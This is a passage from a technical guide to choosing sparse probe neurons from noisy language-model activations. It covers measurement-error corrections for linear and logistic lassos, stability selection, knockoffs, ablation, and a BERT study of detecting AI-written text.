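All the evidence above comes from theorems and from simulations with artificial covariates, mostly normally distributed with simple correlations. Selection is harder with real activations. Many MLP neurons are near zero on most texts and occasionally very large, so their sample covariances converge more slowly than those of normal variables. The true weights may also not be sparse. If 200 neurons in a layer have small non-zero weights, s² ln p is about 370,000, and the lasso will miss most of the weaker ones.

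A researcher can test the corrections on real activations with simulated labels. The researcher treats the average activations over whole documents as the true covariates, assigns known weights to ten neurons, and computes a label from them with added noise. They then replace the averages with ones from a random sample of tokens, estimate the error covariance from a second sample, and fit the clean, naive and corrected lassos. The activations and their errors keep their real correlations, and the correct neurons and signs are known. Running the test with ten neurons from one correlated group, and then with ten chosen at random, would show how much of the remaining failure comes from correlation and how much from noise.

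## Correcting probes for yes-or-no labels

Most probes use the logistic loss, which models the probability that a text has the property as

P(y = 1 | x) = H(μ + βᵀx), with H(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

where μ is an intercept and η = μ + βᵀx is the log-odds. Noise shrinks logistic weights and brings in false neurons much as it does in a linear probe. But subtracting the error covariance, which removes the average effect of noise from a squared-error loss, does not do so for the logistic loss.

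### How noise shrinks a logistic weight

Take a probe with one neuron. The recorded value W leaves some uncertainty about the true value X, with variance v. A probe fitted to W averages H over that uncertainty, which flattens the curve. If X and the error are both normal, the fitted weight is approximately

b ≈ β × (reliability ratio) / √(1 + 0.35β²v)

The numerator is the attenuation of a linear probe. The denominator adds further shrinkage, which *Measurement error and precision medicine* (2019) describes as small when the denominator is close to 1.

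Suppose the true values have variance 1 and the reliability ratio is 0.8, so v = 0.2. A true weight of 1 shrinks to 0.77, and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.97, which is close to the true weight. A true weight of 4 shrinks to about 2.2, and dividing by 0.8 gives only 2.75.

Dividing by the reliability ratio therefore works when β²v is small. *Causal Covariate Selection for the Imputation-based Regression Calibration Method* (2023) puts the limit at 0.5, where the formula gives a shortfall of about 8 percent. With several neurons, the equivalent of β²v is the variance in the log-odds that the recordings don't explain, which is larger for more accurate probes. If the neurons are uncorrelated, all have a reliability of 0.8 and the classes are balanced, a probe at the limit would classify about 74 percent of texts correctly from exact recordings. Under the same assumptions, for a probe that would classify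 95 percent correctly, dividing by the reliability ratio would recover only about a third of each true weight.

Bartlett and Keogh (2016), in *Bayesian correction for covariate measurement error*, give a second justification for when the label is rare. When every probability is small, H(η) is close to e^η. Averaging e^(βX) over normal uncertainty about X with constant variance only multiplies it by a constant, which the intercept absorbs. But a good probe gives some texts a high probability, so the approximation can be inaccurate even when the label is rare.

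Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, tested the correction on synthetic data with a true log-odds effect of 1. Dividing the uncorrected estimate of 0.876 by the estimated reliability of 0.861 gave a corrected estimate of 1.017. Tribbia calls the method a first-order approximation and warns that it may over-correct when outcomes are more strongly non-linear.

For selection, the extra shrinkage matters less than the mixing of weights between correlated neurons. When activations and errors are normally distributed, the denominator is the same for every neuron. Neurons A and B from the earlier example have a correlation of 0.8 and independent errors of variance 0.25. If A's true logistic weight is 4 and B's is zero, the fitted weights are about 1.91 and 0.63. B's weight is 33 percent of A's, the same as in the linear probe. Dividing each weight by its neuron's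 reliability would leave B in the probe.

### Why subtracting a covariance matrix fails

The logistic loss for one text is log(1 + e^η) − yη. Classical error doesn't change the average of the second term, but it raises the average of the first because log(1 + e^η) curves upwards. For small errors, the increase is about

½H(η)(1 − H(η)) bᵀΣ_U b

Noise adds the same amount, bᵀΣ_U b, to the squared error for every text, but the amount it adds to the logistic loss depends on the text's log-odds. If bᵀΣ_U b = 1, the formula gives an increase of 0.125 for a text at even odds, but only 0.009 for one with log-odds of 4, so no single matrix can correct the loss for both texts. Weighting the subtraction by H(η)(1 − H(η)) helps when the noise is small, but the researcher also has to calculate that weight from the noisy activations.

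With normal errors, the logistic loss has no exact correction. An exact correction would be a function of the recorded activations and the label whose average over the noise equals the logistic loss for every possible true activation. Averaging over normal noise always produces a function that extends smoothly to all complex numbers. The logistic loss does not extend this way, because 1 + e^η is zero at η = iπ, where its logarithm is undefined.

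### The conditional-score lasso

Sørensen and colleagues avoid this problem by correcting the equations for the weights instead of correcting the loss. They adapt the conditional-score method that Leonard Stefanski and Raymond Carroll published in 1987. The method assumes normal errors with a known covariance but does not require the true activations to be normal.

The method replaces each recorded vector w with the adjusted covariate w + yΣ_U b, where y is 0 or 1. At the true weights, this vector contains all the information that w and y together carry about the unknown x. Given the adjusted covariate, the probability of a positive label therefore no longer depends on x. It is

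H(μ + bᵀ(w + yΣ_U b) − ½bᵀΣ_U b)

For one neuron with b = 1 and an error variance of 0.25, the adjustment adds 0.25 to the covariate of every positive text and doesn't change negative texts. Subtracting ½bᵀΣ_U b then makes the net change in log-odds +0.125 for positive texts and −0.125 for negative ones.

The fitting procedure resembles Loh and Wainwright's for the linear case:

1. Choose a radius R and a step size α, and start from any intercept μ and weights b.
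2. For each text i, compute the residual rᵢ = yᵢ − H(μ + bᵀwᵢ + (yᵢ − ½)bᵀΣ_U b).
3. Add α Σ rᵢ to the intercept, and add α Σ rᵢ(wᵢ + yᵢΣ_U b) to the weights, using the old b on the right-hand side.
4. If ‖b‖₁ now exceeds R, project b back onto the L1 ball, as in the linear procedure. Leave the intercept alone.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the intercept and weights settle.

Only the projection sets weights to zero, so R controls how many neurons the probe selects. Sørensen and colleagues caution that Loh and Wainwright's guarantees for the linear procedure may not apply here. In a test with 100 observations and 500 covariates, ten random starting points all led to nearly the same weights.

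### Choosing the radius with the elbow rule

The conditional-score lasso has no loss to cross-validate because its update is not the gradient of any function. If it were, a small change in A's weight would change B's update as much as the same change in B's weight would change A's update. The adjusted covariate breaks this symmetry because it depends on the weights and differs between positive and negative texts. Ordinary logistic loss on held-out texts would be a poor substitute, for the same reason that uncorrected cross-validation is a poor choice in the linear case.

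Sørensen and colleagues instead use the elbow rule, which Rosenbaum and Tsybakov also use to choose δ. The researcher plots the number of selected neurons against the radius and looks for the flat part of the curve, where the selected set should depend little on the exact radius. But false neurons can also stay selected throughout the flat part, and some curves have no clear elbow. Nghiem and Potgieter call the choice somewhat subjective and note that it has no automated version.

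Sørensen and colleagues ran the naive and corrected lassos over a range of radii in their simulations instead of choosing one, so they could compare the two at equal rates of false selection. They used 100 observations of 500 uncorrelated covariates, with an error variance of 0.2. At a given false-selection rate, the corrected lasso found more of the relevant covariates than the naive lasso when there were five, but was only marginally better when there were ten.

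### Genes and tumour relapse

Sørensen and colleagues also applied the method to gene-expression data from 144 Wilms tumours, a childhood kidney cancer. The label was whether the tumour came back after treatment, which happened in 53 cases. The chip measured each gene several times, so they could estimate each gene's error variance. They assumed the errors of different genes were uncorrelated.

For many genes, the error variance was large compared with the variance between samples. Sørensen and colleagues kept a gene only if its error variance was less than half the between-sample variance, which corresponds to a reliability above 0.5. Only 1,857 of the 20,931 genes passed.

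The naive lasso, tuned by cross-validation, selected 22 genes. The conditional-score lasso selected 10 or 11 at every radius between 0.5 and 1.5 times the L1 norm of the naive weights. The final fit used the upper end of this range and selected 11 genes, some with much larger weights than in the naive fit.

The shorter list is not evidence of better selection, because nobody knows which genes truly predict relapse. The two fits also used different tuning rules, and a stricter penalty would have shortened the naive list too. Nghiem and Potgieter reanalysed the same tumours with the same filtering rule, which 2,074 genes passed. The naive lasso selected 26 of these genes and the conditional-score lasso selected 13, including four that the naive lasso had left out. Nghiem and Potgieter's own method selected three, all of which were on both other lists.

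### A selector that needs no error covariance

Sørensen, Frigessi and Thoresen (2014), in *Covariate Selection in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models With Measurement Error*, extend the matrix uncertainty selector to logistic and other non-linear models. Their generalised matrix uncertainty selector finds the smallest ‖b‖₁ for which every neuron's covariance with the logistic residual is at most

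λ + δ‖b‖₁ × (root mean square of H(η)(1 − H(η)) over the texts)

The extra allowance comes from a first-order approximation to the effect of the noise on H. It is at most δ‖b‖₁/4, because H(1 − H) never exceeds 1/4. The method alternates between updating the probabilities and solving a linear program, and isn't guaranteed to converge. A lasso version replaces the linear program with a faster calculation. The researcher first chooses λ by cross-validating an ordinary lasso, then raises δ from zero and applies the elbow rule.

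Sørensen and colleagues tested both versions on 200 observations of 500 uncorrelated covariates, of which ten were relevant, each with a weight of 1. The table gives the average numbers of true and false selections for the lasso version and the naive lasso, at the penalty with the best cross-validated prediction and at the stricter penalty from the one-standard-error rule.

| Fit | Error standard deviation 0.2, true / false | Error standard deviation 0.5, true / false |
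|---|---|---|
| Naive lasso, best prediction | 9.6 / 40.4 | 8.5 / 31.7 |
| Naive lasso, stricter penalty | 8.9 / 15.2 | 7.1 / 11.6 |
| Lasso version of the selector, best prediction | 8.6 / 10.1 | 7.4 / 11.7 |
| Lasso version of the selector, stricter penalty | 8.6 / 8.2 | 6.5 / 7.1 |

The selector made far fewer false selections than the naive lasso at the same λ. But with the larger errors, the naive lasso did almost as well with the stricter penalty alone, because the selector, like its linear counterpart, only makes the naive method stricter. Sørensen and colleagues saw the same pattern in data on bone density and gene expression, where their method removed genes from the naive list without adding any. The selector is still a reasonable way to choose a stricter penalty when Σ_U is unknown.

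### Adding noise and extrapolating back

Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) estimates the effect of measurement error by adding more error to the data. The researcher adds simulated errors with covariance mΣ_U to the recorded activations, which raises the total error covariance to (1 + m)Σ_U, and refits the probe. This is repeated perhaps 100 times at each of several values of m, such as 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and the weights are averaged at each value. The researcher then fits a curve to each averaged weight as a function of m and extends it to m = −1, where the total error covariance is zero. The method works with any loss, but the result depends on the type of curve chosen.

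In a linear probe with one neuron, a true weight of 1 and a reliability of 0.5, the weights at m = 0, 1 and 2 are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.25. A quadratic through these points gives 0.75 at m = −1, which is 25% below the true weight. At a reliability of 0.8, the same method gives 0.97.

Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, found a similar bias in their simulations of linear and logistic regression. SIMEX had a median bias of −19 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for regression calibration, which here means dividing by the reliability ratio. However, their logistic simulations used a weak effect, where division works best. For the earlier neuron with a true logistic weight of 4 and a reliability of 0.8, SIMEX with a quadratic gives about 3.1, which is closer to the true weight than the 2.75 from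 division.

Ordinary SIMEX is unsuitable for selecting neurons because if the lasso gives a neuron a nonzero weight in even one simulated dataset, the neuron's extrapolated weight is almost always nonzero. In an example from Nghiem and Potgieter with 500 covariates, five of them relevant, SIMEX selected 174 and the naive lasso selected five.

Their method, SIMSELEX, adds a selection step before the extrapolation. It fits a quadratic curve to each neuron's weights across the noise levels, with a group lasso penalty that sets the whole curve to zero if the weights are small throughout. It then refits the remaining curves without a penalty and extrapolates them. Nghiem and Potgieter tested it on logistic data with 300 observations, five relevant covariates and an error variance of about 0.2. The table shows the average number of true and false selections with 500 covariates.

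| Fit | All relevant weights 1, true / false | Relevant weights from 1 to 2, true / false |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso on exact covariates | 5.0 / 5.1 | 5.0 / 9.0 |
| Naive lasso | 5.0 / 5.0 | 4.9 / 6.3 |
| Conditional-score lasso | 2.9 / 1.8 | 3.2 / 2.7 |
| SIMSELEX | 4.8 / 0.05 | 4.6 / 0.07 |

SIMSELEX did far better than the lasso fitted to exact covariates, so its advantage cannot come only from correcting for noise. Much of it probably comes from selecting twice. The naive lasso made no more false selections than the lasso fitted to exact covariates, so noise was not causing false selections in this design, where neighbouring covariates had a correlation of only 0.25. The conditional-score lasso missed about two of the five relevant covariates, which Nghiem and Potgieter suggest may be due to the difficulty of choosing its radius.

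Stronger correlations could make the selection step fail, because it uses weights from data that are even noisier than the original. In the linear example, A, B and the uncorrelated neuron C have true weights of 1, 0 and 0.3. Without a penalty, B's weight is 0.22 at m = 0 and 0.25 at m = 1 and 2, while C's falls from 0.24 to 0.20 and then 0.17. A selection step that keeps C will therefore also keep B, and a quadratic extrapolation then gives B a weight of 0.15 instead of zero.

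### Fitting a linear probe to a 0/1 label

A simpler option is to treat the label as a number, 0 or 1, and use the corrected linear lasso or CoCoLasso. Subtracting Σ_U doesn't require a continuous label. The corrected fit estimates the best linear predictor of the label from the true activations, even when the effects are strong or the errors aren't normal.

That predictor doesn't always have the same relevant neurons as the logistic probe, but it does if the activations are jointly normal. Their covariance with the label is then cΣ_X β, where β holds the logistic weights and c is the average of H(η)(1 − H(η)), so the linear weights are cβ, with the same zeros and signs as β. The zeros and signs also match if the activations are normal within each class, with the same covariance matrix in both. The shortcut is also reasonable for weak probes whose probabilities mostly fall between about 0.2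 and 0.8, where H is close to a straight line.

Using a linear probe in place of a logistic one can fail when activations are skewed, even without noise. Suppose neuron A takes the values 0, 1 and 2, with log-odds of −2, 1 and 4, so the probabilities are 0.12, 0.73 and 0.98. Neuron B equals 1 when A equals 2 and 0 otherwise, and its logistic weight is zero. A straight line through the first two probabilities would predict 1.34 at A = 2, so the linear probe gives B a weight of −0.36, which lowers the prediction to 0.98. MLP neurons that are usually near zero and occasionally very large could easily produce such errors. One check is to fit linear and logistic lassos to the recorded activations, with penalties that select equal numbers of neurons. If the selected neurons differ a lot, using the linear probe is risky.

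When the shortcut is valid, it has the best theoretical support for selecting neurons from noisy activations. The linear proofs assume a linear model for the label, but with a fixed number of neurons, their large-sample argument holds as long as the residual is uncorrelated with the true activations, which is always the case for the best linear predictor. The true activations must still satisfy the irrepresentable condition.

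For exact recordings, the logistic lasso has its own irrepresentable condition, based on a covariance matrix in which each text counts in proportion to H(η)(1 − H(η)), so texts with H(η) near 1/2 count most. For noisy recordings, Sørensen and colleagues do not prove in either paper that their logistic method selects the right covariates. For the generalised selector, they show only that the true weights satisfy its full constraint if λ and δ are large enough. Nghiem and Potgieter support SIMSELEX with simulations alone. Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague report that a 2025 extension of the matrix uncertainty selector selects covariates effectively for yes-or-no labels, but they do not describe a selection theorem for it.

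## Checking a selected set of neurons

With real labels, nobody knows which neurons are relevant, so researchers can't count a probe's false selections directly. They usually measure accuracy on held-out texts instead, but a probe can predict almost as well from the wrong neurons.

### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

In the earlier example, neurons A and B have true weights of 1 and 0, each recording has an error variance of 0.25, and the label noise has a variance of 1. If the neurons' true values are correlated at 0.95, a probe on A alone explains 40 percent of the variance in the label, and a probe on B alone explains 36 percent. This small loss of accuracy is the only sign that the second probe uses an irrelevant neuron.

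At the correlation of 0.8 used in most of the earlier examples, adding B slightly improves the predictions, so selecting neurons by accuracy would wrongly keep it. Refitting without a penalty doesn't help either. At λ = 0.1, it raises B's weight from 0.168 in the naive lasso to 0.217.

Accuracy also depends on the classifier. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) separated the quality of a neuron ranking from the quality of the classifier that uses it. They ranked the residual-stream coordinates of a multilingual BERT in three ways: by the weights of a linear probe, by greedy selection with a Gaussian classifier, and by the difference in mean activation between labels. They then tested the linear and Gaussian classifiers with each ranking, its reverse and a random ranking, in 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute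 and layer.

In about half of the combinations, one classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. For small sets of neurons, the linear classifier was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. A fair comparison of two selected sets therefore needs the same classifier for both, and preferably also a second classifier that was not used to choose either set.

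Fan and colleagues suggest scoring a method by how much its top neurons overlap with those of other methods. This avoids relying on one classifier, but it can't rule out that B was falsely selected, because all the methods use the same recordings and B's correlation with A also gives B a large mean difference.

### Selecting again from a second recording

The easiest check is to record the same texts again, varying whatever causes the measurement error, and rerun the lasso with the same penalty. Neurons selected in only one of the two runs depend on the particular errors in that recording. The selection also changes when the texts change, so the overlap between two samples of texts serves as a baseline. If two recordings of the same texts share 95 percent of their selected neurons and two samples of texts share 60 percent, most of the instability comes from sampling texts.

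This check misses chance correlations between the true activations and the label noise, because they are the same in both recordings. It also misses B, which the lasso selects because noise attenuates A's weight by the same amount in each recording.

Averaging the recordings is more informative because it changes the amount of noise. The table gives the unpenalised weights of neurons A, B and C. Neuron C is uncorrelated with A and B and has a true weight of 0.3.

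| Recordings averaged | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.661 | 0.217 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.160 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 0.864 | 0.102 | 0.282 |

As the noise falls, B's weight falls and the weights of the relevant neurons rise. A falling weight is a reason to suspect a false selection, but it isn't proof. If B's true weight were 0.2, its estimate would also fall, from 0.349 to 0.315 with two recordings. When reliability is below about 0.63 in this example, a modest reduction in noise makes B's false weight grow instead.

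### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed running the lasso on many random halves of the data, about 100 in practice, and keeping the variables that it selects in a large share of them. They found that thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 give similar results. If the lasso selects q of p variables on average and the threshold is π, the expected number of false selections is at most

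q²/((2π − 1)p)

With 10,240 neurons and a threshold of 0.9, a researcher who lets the lasso select up to 90 neurons per half can expect at most one false selection.

The bound assumes that the irrelevant variables are interchangeable, so that the lasso is equally likely to select any of them. Measurement error breaks this assumption because it makes the lasso more likely to select irrelevant neurons that correlate with relevant ones. With 20,000 texts, each half has 10,000. If the error variance is 2.5 percent and the penalty is 0.043, as in the earlier example, the lasso selects B in about 94 percent of the halves on average, which passes even the strictest of the usual thresholds.

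Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed the assumption by instead bounding the number of variables with a low selection probability that still pass the threshold. They split the data into pairs of halves with no texts in common. For a lasso that selects 50 of 1,000 variables, a threshold of 0.6 lets through at most a quarter as many variables of below-average selection probability as a single half-sample fit selects. This result holds without assumptions about the data, but the bound does not cover B, because B's selection probability is high. Stability selection removes false neurons that are selected because of chance in sampling, but not those created by consistent attenuation.

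Meinshausen and Bühlmann also proposed the randomised lasso, which multiplies each variable's penalty by a random factor in every run. They proved that, for exact covariates, it can select correctly even when the irrepresentable condition fails. However, the randomised lasso doesn't solve the problem with B. Suppose each neuron's penalty is randomly set to either 0.1 or 0.5, and the error variance is again 0.25. In a large sample, the lasso selects B when B's own penalty is 0.1 and drops it when that penalty is 0.5. The same is true of C, so B and C have equal selection frequencies and no threshold can separate them.

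Stability selection can also reject neurons that matter. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, studied several noisy proxies for one unobserved variable. The lasso tends to pick one proxy in each run, more or less at random, so each proxy is selected less often. In their simulation, ten proxies with a correlation of 0.9 to an important variable had lower selection proportions than many of the directly observed variables with weaker effects. They instead count how often the lasso selects at least one member of a correlated cluster. A researcher who applies this to a probe would report that neuron A or neuron B matters, which is a weaker claim than naming one of them but more likely to be right.

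### Planting a known response

The earlier test of the corrections, which plants a response with known weights in real activations, can also show what mistakes to expect from a particular probe. Meinshausen and Bühlmann ran a related test on the expression of 4,088 genes in 115 bacterial samples. They applied the same shuffle across the samples to all but six of the genes, so the shuffled genes kept their correlations with one another. A lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. But shuffling also removed the correlations between the six unshuffled genes and the rest. Correlations of this kind lead a lasso to select false neurons when the data are noisy, and a planted response preserves them.

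The test is most informative when it resembles the real probe. The planted weights should be similar in size to the real ones, with enough label noise to match the real probe's accuracy. For a yes-or-no label, the researcher draws each label from the logistic probability instead of adding noise. The clean, naive and corrected fits should all use the same method for choosing λ as the real analysis.

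For errors that don't come from sampling tokens, the researcher can make realistic noise by taking the difference between two recordings of each text, dividing it by √2 and flipping its sign at random. Using the whole vector of differences preserves the correlations between the neurons' errors.

False selections in the clean fit come from correlation, chance or too small a penalty. Any additional false selections in the naive fit come from measurement error. In Sørensen and colleagues' block simulation with the larger error variance, measurement error accounted for about three quarters of the naive lasso's false selections.

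The activations that stand in for the true covariates should be as accurate as possible. If the researcher treats a single noisy recording as the truth and adds noise, the test understates the problem, because the existing noise has already weakened the correlations between neurons. For A and B, the penalty needed to exclude B would appear to be 0.286 when it is really 0.444. The test also can't reveal errors that the repeated recordings failed to measure, since the added noise doesn't include them.

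### Comparing the naive and corrected sets

The lists of neurons selected by the naive and corrected lasso should come from the same texts and be compared at similar sizes, since a stricter penalty alone would shorten either list. A neuron that only the naive lasso selects may be a false selection. If measurement error caused its selection, it should correlate with a neuron in the corrected set. If it doesn't, the corrected lasso may have missed a relevant neuron, because the correction makes estimates more variable.

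In the same block simulation, about 94 percent of the covariates that the correction removed were false, if every covariate in the corrected set was also in the naive set. This figure is a rough guide, and researchers can use a planted response to estimate it for their own activations.

If only the corrected lasso selects a neuron, noise may have cancelled the neuron's weight in the uncorrected lasso, as it does for B when B's true weight is −0.33. Selection by both the corrected and uncorrected lasso is a useful check, but it only accounts for the noise included in the estimated error covariance. These neurons could still be false selections because of correlation, or because the researcher underestimated the noise.

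### Knockoffs

None of these comparisons limits the share of false neurons in the final list. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) introduced a method that does, provided the covariates are measured without error. The researcher builds a fake copy, or knockoff, of each neuron that has the same correlations with the other neurons but adds no information about the label, then uses the lasso to score the originals and copies together. An irrelevant neuron is as likely to score below its copy as above it, so the number of copies that score above their originals indicates how many irrelevant neurons score above their copies. If 50 neurons score above their copies by more than some margin and four copies score above their originals by more than that margin, the estimated share of false selections is (4 + 1)/50, or 10 percent.

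The knockoff method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of selections that are false. *A knockoff filter for high-dimensional selective inference* (Barber and Candès, 2016) extended the guarantee to cover selections with the wrong sign. Another version lets the labels depend on the covariates in any way, but the researcher has to know the covariates' joint distribution. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) showed that errors in the assumed distribution inflate the false discovery rate in proportion to their size. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still lists this kind of robustness as a direction for further research.

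Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to 512 SAE latents from Pythia 70M and selected 129 for sentiment at a target false discovery rate of 10 percent, or about 13 false selections on average. The study drew the knockoff copies from a normal distribution, which is a doubtful model for latents that are usually zero, so the actual rate could be higher.

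Ordinary knockoffs have a more basic problem with noisy activations. With knockoffs, a selected neuron is a false discovery if its recorded value doesn't help predict the target once the other recorded values are known. B's recorded value does help, because it improves the estimate of A's true value. In a large sample, the unpenalised weights are 0.217 for B and zero for B's knockoff copy, so B beats its copy and counts as a correct discovery. The guarantee is valid, but it applies to the recorded values rather than the true ones. The estimator in *Estimating the False Discovery Rate of Variable Selection* (2024) has the same limitation, though its estimate is otherwise useful to report beside the cross-validation error.

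Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible Feature Selection for High-Dimensional Measurement Error Models*, adapted knockoffs to additive measurement error. The errors are unobserved, so nobody can build exact knockoff copies of the true covariates. Their method instead uses test statistics that correct for the bias. They proved that the false discovery rate stays below the chosen level as the sample grows. Someone naming neurons would want this guarantee, but it holds only in large samples and limits only the average share of false selections. At a rate of 10 percent, a list of 50 neurons could contain five false ones on average, and the researcher wouldn't know which.

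### Ablation and patching

Changing a neuron's value in the network tests whether the network uses that neuron, which is often what the researcher ultimately wants to know. It also avoids the noise in the recordings, because the intervention acts on the value the network computes.

The type of intervention matters greatly. Antverg and Belinkov found that they could set about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 to zero without affecting the word predictions. Shifting coordinates towards their average for the opposite label was much better at changing the predictions. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 coordinates changed the gender of the predicted word but kept its dictionary form in 37 percent of cases, while setting the same 50 to zero never did. The ranking by mean difference usually had lower probing accuracy than the other two rankings, but it was generally the best at finding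 coordinates that changed the prediction in this way.

Ablation can miss a relevant neuron when others carry the same information. It can also appear to confirm a wrongly selected neuron if the network uses that neuron for something else that affects the output. Researchers usually compare the selected neurons with random sets of the same size, which is an easy test to pass. A stricter control is to ablate, in place of each selected neuron, the unselected neuron most correlated with it. If ablating the substitutes has the same effect, the experiment gives no reason to prefer the selected neurons.

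### A study of AI-text detection in BERT

The study by Blicharz and Grunwald shows how these checks can be combined. For each of six language models, they took 3,750 texts written by humans and 3,750 written by the model. They passed each text through BERT once and stored the residual stream at a special token that BERT places at the start, which gave 9,216 coordinates over 12 layers. A typical L1 probe selected between 58 and 85 of these coordinates, depending on the language model.

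The selection was stable. On average, two of a model's 15 runs shared 67 to 76 percent of the coordinates that either had selected. But the runs came from five-fold cross-validation repeated three times, so any two training sets had 75 to 80 percent of their texts in common, and training on random halves of the texts would have been a harder test. Blicharz and Grunwald also chose the penalty that gave the most stable lists among those with at least 50 coordinates, which partly explains the stability.

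If the 15 runs had used random halves, the stability selection bound would be 0.6 to 1.3 false coordinates per model, but it would still assume interchangeable coordinates. In BERT, each layer adds to the residual stream of the layer before, so the same coordinate in neighbouring layers is probably correlated. Noise could therefore move a selection from one layer to the next without much effect on accuracy. This matters for one of the study's main findings, that the last layer holds 30 to 36 percent of the stable coordinates for the four instruction-tuned models but only 4 to 13 percent for the two base models.

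For the patching test, Blicharz and Grunwald trained a separate L2 probe on all 9,216 coordinates. They then replaced the selected coordinates in a human-written text's stored vector with those of a machine-written text from the same domain. This changed the probe's classification for 1.1 to 8.2 percent of texts, 10 to 16 times as often as replacing random sets of coordinates. Patching human-written coordinates into machine-written texts changed 0.7 to 5.7 percent of classifications. However, setting the selected coordinates to their averages lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six models and by 1.06 points for the sixth.

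These interventions changed the probe's input and did not rerun BERT. They are good evidence that the probe relies on the selected coordinates, but a falsely selected neuron would pass the same test. Changing B's recorded value by one unit moves the output of the probe on A and B by 0.217, although B's true weight is zero. The small effect of averaging suggests that many other coordinates carry the same signal, and the lasso's choice among coordinates is least certain when they do. For texts by GPT-2, a ranking that scored each coordinate separately selected 86 coordinates, about as many as the L1 probe, but the two lists shared only about 15.

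How much of this uncertainty is due to noise depends on the question. If the true covariate is BERT's activation on exactly those tokens, rounding is the only source of error, and it is probably small. If the question is how BERT responds to a writer's or a model's text in general, one passage is a noisy sample. Several further checks could then separate noise from correlation:

- Record a second passage from the same source for each text, estimate the error covariance and rerun the selection on the averages. Noise is a likely cause where a coordinate's weight falls while a correlated neighbour's rises.
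- Plant a response on coordinates in layers 11 and 12, and count how often the lasso selects the same coordinate in the wrong layer. Mistakes with clean activations come mainly from correlation, and the extra mistakes with noisy ones come from noise.
- Patch layer 11 inside BERT and let the model recompute layer 12. This would test whether the later layer's signal depends on the selected coordinates.

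### What to report

A reader can judge a list of selected neurons only with some information about how the researcher measured and chose them. A report on a sparse probe should state:

- **The true covariate.** "The average activation over the whole document, in the full-precision model" tells a reader which errors count. "The neuron's activation" does not.
- **Reliability ratios on the texts used for the probe.** These should cover the selected neurons and their closest correlates, because an average over the layer can hide a few very noisy neurons.
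- **The error covariance and its source.** This includes what varied between recordings, how many texts the researcher repeated, whether the matrix is diagonal, and whether it describes one recording or an average.
- **How λ was chosen.** Cross-validation, a formula based on chance correlations and a search for stable lists can give very different numbers of neurons.
- **Both selected sets, naive and corrected, with signs and weights.** The neurons on which they disagree are the ones to check first.
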